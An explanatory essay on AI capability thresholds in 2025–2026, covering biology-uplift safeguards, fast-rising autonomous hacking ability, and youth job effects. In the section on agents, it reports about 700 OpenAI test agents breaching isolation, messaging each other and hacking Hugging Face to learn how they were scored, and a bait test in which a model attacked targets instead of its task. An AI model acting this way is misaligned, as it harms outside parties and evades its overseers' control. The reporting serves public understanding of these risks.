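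## AI thresholds of 2025 and 2026: how much warning there was

AI has now produced its own foreseen crises. In 2025 two AI companies announced that their models might have reached a dangerous level of ability in biology, and in 2026 one of them said a model had reached that level in cybersecurity. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Meanwhile, economists were debating whether AI was already keeping young people out of office jobs.

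### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The dates for biology and cybersecurity are unusually exact because the leading companies publish *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards (the "if" in an if-then commitment). OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

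A model is "High" in biology if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic training who are trying to create a biological or chemical threat. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal.

Anthropic has a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crosses it needs safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which make it harder to misuse or steal.

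The companies write these thresholds, run many of the tests and decide when a model has crossed one. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critique from May 2025, pointed out that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced AI. When a company announces a crossing therefore depends on how cautious it is as well as on what its model can do.

### Biology: safeguards before proof

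Anthropic acted first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was well below the threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to come close soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next leading model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May, about three months after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while still testing whether the new model had crossed the threshold.

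Anthropic gave two reasons. It wanted the safeguards ready before they might be required, and it expected the first version to need debugging. It also noted that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell whether the model has crossed it. Waiting for a clear result therefore delays a company most when it has the least time to prepare.

A month later, on 18 June, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. On 17 July, 29 days later, it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High, again as a precaution. A month was enough because OpenAI had already done most of the work, building early versions of the safeguards into previous models, including o3, which was below the threshold. These safeguards included training the models to refuse dangerous requests, automatically monitoring for and blocking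 suspicious answers, and suspending the accounts of people who misuse the product.

The best test of whether AI helped novices took place that same summer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Neither group received any laboratory training except in safety. The AI models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology.

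The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

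So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so 13 people in the AI group, or 17%, would have had to succeed for the main comparison to reach the usual 5% significance level. The AI group's actual success rate was under 7%. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

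Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many failures followed wrong advice on a step that needed no manual skill, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, though novices may still be unable to carry out better advice.

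The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. By October 2026 the best models answered biology questions better but still struggled to complete a whole design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

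A policymaker who wanted proof before acting on the models of May 2025 would still have been waiting 18 months later. The trial ended in August 2025, its results came out in February 2026, and the analysis of what went wrong appeared in November 2026. By then the companies had replaced the models several times. Anthropic and OpenAI may have introduced their safeguards earlier than the May 2025 models required, but they would probably have needed them for the next generation or two.

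Governments were slower. An attacker with good advice still needs materials, so one obvious protection is to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*, the White House issued a stricter screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in an executive order. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 28 months after OpenAI's notice. If the White House had met the deadline and allowed the same time to introduce the rules, they would have taken full effect in July 2026.

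The policy will also apply only to buyers with federal research money, so privately funded laboratories and individuals can still use suppliers that don't screen. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the British government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. That was more than a year after both companies had introduced their safeguards.

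### Cyber-attacks: a trend that kept getting faster

In cybersecurity, researchers could measure the growing danger. AISI measures AI models' 80% time horizons on hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

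A rough hindcast can start from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025 and which had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes in AISI's tests. An eight-hour horizon is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings.

| Basis | AI reliably completes eight-hour hacking tasks |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | January 2029 |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | August 2027 |
| What happened | By May 2026 |

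By May, Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding in every attempt at AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. A planner relying on the first estimate would have expected more than three years of warning but would have had less than eight months.

The comparison rests on only six long tasks, and AISI had few human completion times for them. The target systems were also simpler than real ones. However, AISI limited how much text a model could process on each task so that it could compare models over time, which made the newer models look weaker than they were. The errors could go either way, but they would have to be very large to bring eight months back up to three years.

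In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. This was a deliberate use of the adaptation buffer. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI says that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

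OpenAI gave public notice before each of its designations, but never much:

| Designation | Public notice | Date of designation | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| High in cybersecurity | 23 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 13 days |
| Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

The January notice was a post by Sam Altman saying that OpenAI would reach High "soon", according to *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026), on the security site HackerNoob.tips. In August, OpenAI had hardly more warning than the public. Tests over the previous few days had shown a large advance in an unreleased model, Astra, and the company had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out Critical, according to its *Responding to the next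 frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). More openness would therefore not have given the public much more notice.

The warning period looks longer when measured from an earlier event. OpenAI's classification went from High to Critical in 208 days, just under seven months. OpenAI had published the framework 32 months before it declared Astra Critical, so the type of danger was on record long enough to prepare a measure that takes 24 months. But preparation would have had to start by September 2024, only a few months after AISI found that models could barely complete beginners' tasks, and few finance ministers would have paid for it on that evidence.

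By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to declare the threshold crossed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

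For everyone else, safety depended partly on the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts, so the real chance could be far lower. But refusals at this rate are not enough by themselves to stop someone who can keep trying.

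Access controls also work only for a limited time. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, anyone will be able to download a model with Astra's abilities starting sometime between January and April 2027.

AISI was still catching up with the models at the end of 2026. It had spent five months building its hardest simulated network, "Zero Energy", which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both broke into it, the successor in just over five hours. A model solved the test the first time AISI used it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the test had been expected to last until 2027, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.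 At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks models can do doubles while a five-month test is being built, so its designers have to plan for models that don't exist yet.

Zero Energy had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought many real networks might be less secure than the simulated one. Attackers were already using AI in less advanced ways. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

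Governments had good advice ready but much less equipment. Haigh told organisations to disconnect services that don't need the internet, repair flaws within hours, keep tested backups and take offline any old systems that nobody can monitor. He acknowledged that none of this was new. A firm could do some of it during the 25 days between OpenAI's August notice and the designation, but a hospital that depends on an old system can't replace it in that time. Britain is also building an AI-based national cyber defence, which may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

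### Agents that left their instructions behind

In 2016, long before AI agents were much use, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, explained how a system could pursue a goal in ways its designers did not intend. Ten years later, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task.

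Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scoring them.

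The most important safeguard missing from the test was already in use on OpenAI's public products. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI tested this protection in retrospect and believes it would have prevented the breach. OpenAI evidently had not applied it to the agents in the test. After the breach, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training systems and their network connections, expanded monitoring and raised its standards for how reliably models follow restrictions. By 7 August, it had extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and testing.

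OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. In early August it also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. It held back larger training runs for later versions of Astra, and restarted the biggest on 28 August, nearly seven weeks after the breach began. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

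Better forecasting would have made little difference here. This type of failure had been publicly known for ten years, and the repairs that let OpenAI resume most of its training took weeks. The company could have made them at any earlier time without knowing when agents would become capable of such an attack. This is close to what Bazerman calls a predictable surprise, although hindsight makes it look easier to prevent. Before July, isolating a test so strictly would have slowed research to protect against something that might not happen.

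An inexpensive test could also have given a more specific warning. After the breach, OpenAI set difficult tasks in a simulated environment and left bait that an agent could attack instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the bait in 56% of the tests. Seeing this result in June would have given a company good reason to check its isolation before running 1,200 agents. Astra never attacked the bait, which is encouraging. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than bad behaviour is of danger.

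### Entry-level jobs: a transition in dispute

No one announces when AI has crossed a threshold for jobs. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Three months later, Stanford economists reported that employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI was already falling behind. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended their payroll records, which cover millions of American workers, to June 2026.

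Researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% is a relative decline, not the share of these jobs that disappeared. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, the gap is 19%, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the other occupations. Employers mostly seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

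Other things could have caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made junior staff harder to train. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revised study, reports that the gap remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, or after adjusting for interest rates and remote work. The gap also kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. Employment fell most where people use AI to automate tasks and held steady or rose where AI mainly assists them, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

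Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI, and they list several of the study's weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in their payroll records than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring go in the same direction but depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis.

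Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but argue that it is a mistake to blame AI. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until 30 November of that year, so any fall in hiring that began earlier must have started for another reason.

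Several studies find little or no effect, including one by the Yale Budget Lab and a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked a survey of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either in 11 exposed occupations and ruled out an average change of more than a few percent.

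These results don't necessarily conflict with the Stanford study. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so a large fall in their hiring can go unnoticed in a national average. Suppose they hold 8% of the jobs in an exposed occupation. If their employment drops by 19% and nobody else's changes, total employment in that occupation falls by only 1.5%, which a survey could easily miss. The Danish study also covers roughly the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before firms had capable agents.

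Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that several of the best-known studies compare an occupation's exposure to AI with its employment trend. With these comparisons, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that affected the same occupations at the same time. More months of data will help, since the effect of interest rates should fade while the effect of AI should grow. But if economists need two more years to agree and the gap keeps widening by four points every 11 months, the gap will have reached about 28% by then.

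For people early in their careers, much of the time to prepare has already passed. Someone who was 22 when ChatGPT came out was 25 or 26 by June 2026, and had started their career in a labour market that economists were still arguing about. If AI caused the changes in that market, the transition was under way before Amodei gave his warning.

A government can act before it knows whether AI or interest rates caused the fall in hiring. A temporary subsidy for employers who take on beginners would help in either case, and the government could let it lapse if hiring recovered. But advising students to avoid office work could turn out as badly as Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

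Existing help is a poor fit for graduates who can't find a first job, because American unemployment insurance generally pays only people who have lost one. The most useful new preparation is better measurement. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab now updates its main results every month, which should help people notice changes sooner, though monthly updates alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

### Warnings and preparations compared

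The early warnings in this table are clear statements of the danger, and people had raised some of the same concerns before.

| Foreseen crisis | Early warning | Firm evidence | Threshold declared or harm seen | Preparation in place at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | December 2023 | None yet that AI gets novices through the laboratory work | Precautionary safeguards from May 2025 (Anthropic) and July 2025 (OpenAI) | Refusals, filters and monitoring at both companies; stricter American DNA screening not fully in force until October 2027 |
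| AI that carries out cyber-attacks | December 2023 | February to May 2026 | High in February 2026, Critical in September 2026 | Restricted access to the strongest models; official security advice that many organisations had not followed |
| Agents acting outside their instructions | 2016 | July 2026 | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Safeguards on public products but not on the agents in the test |
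| Loss of entry-level jobs | May 2025 | Still disputed | A 19% employment gap by June 2026, cause uncertain | Unemployment insurance that most new graduates can't claim |
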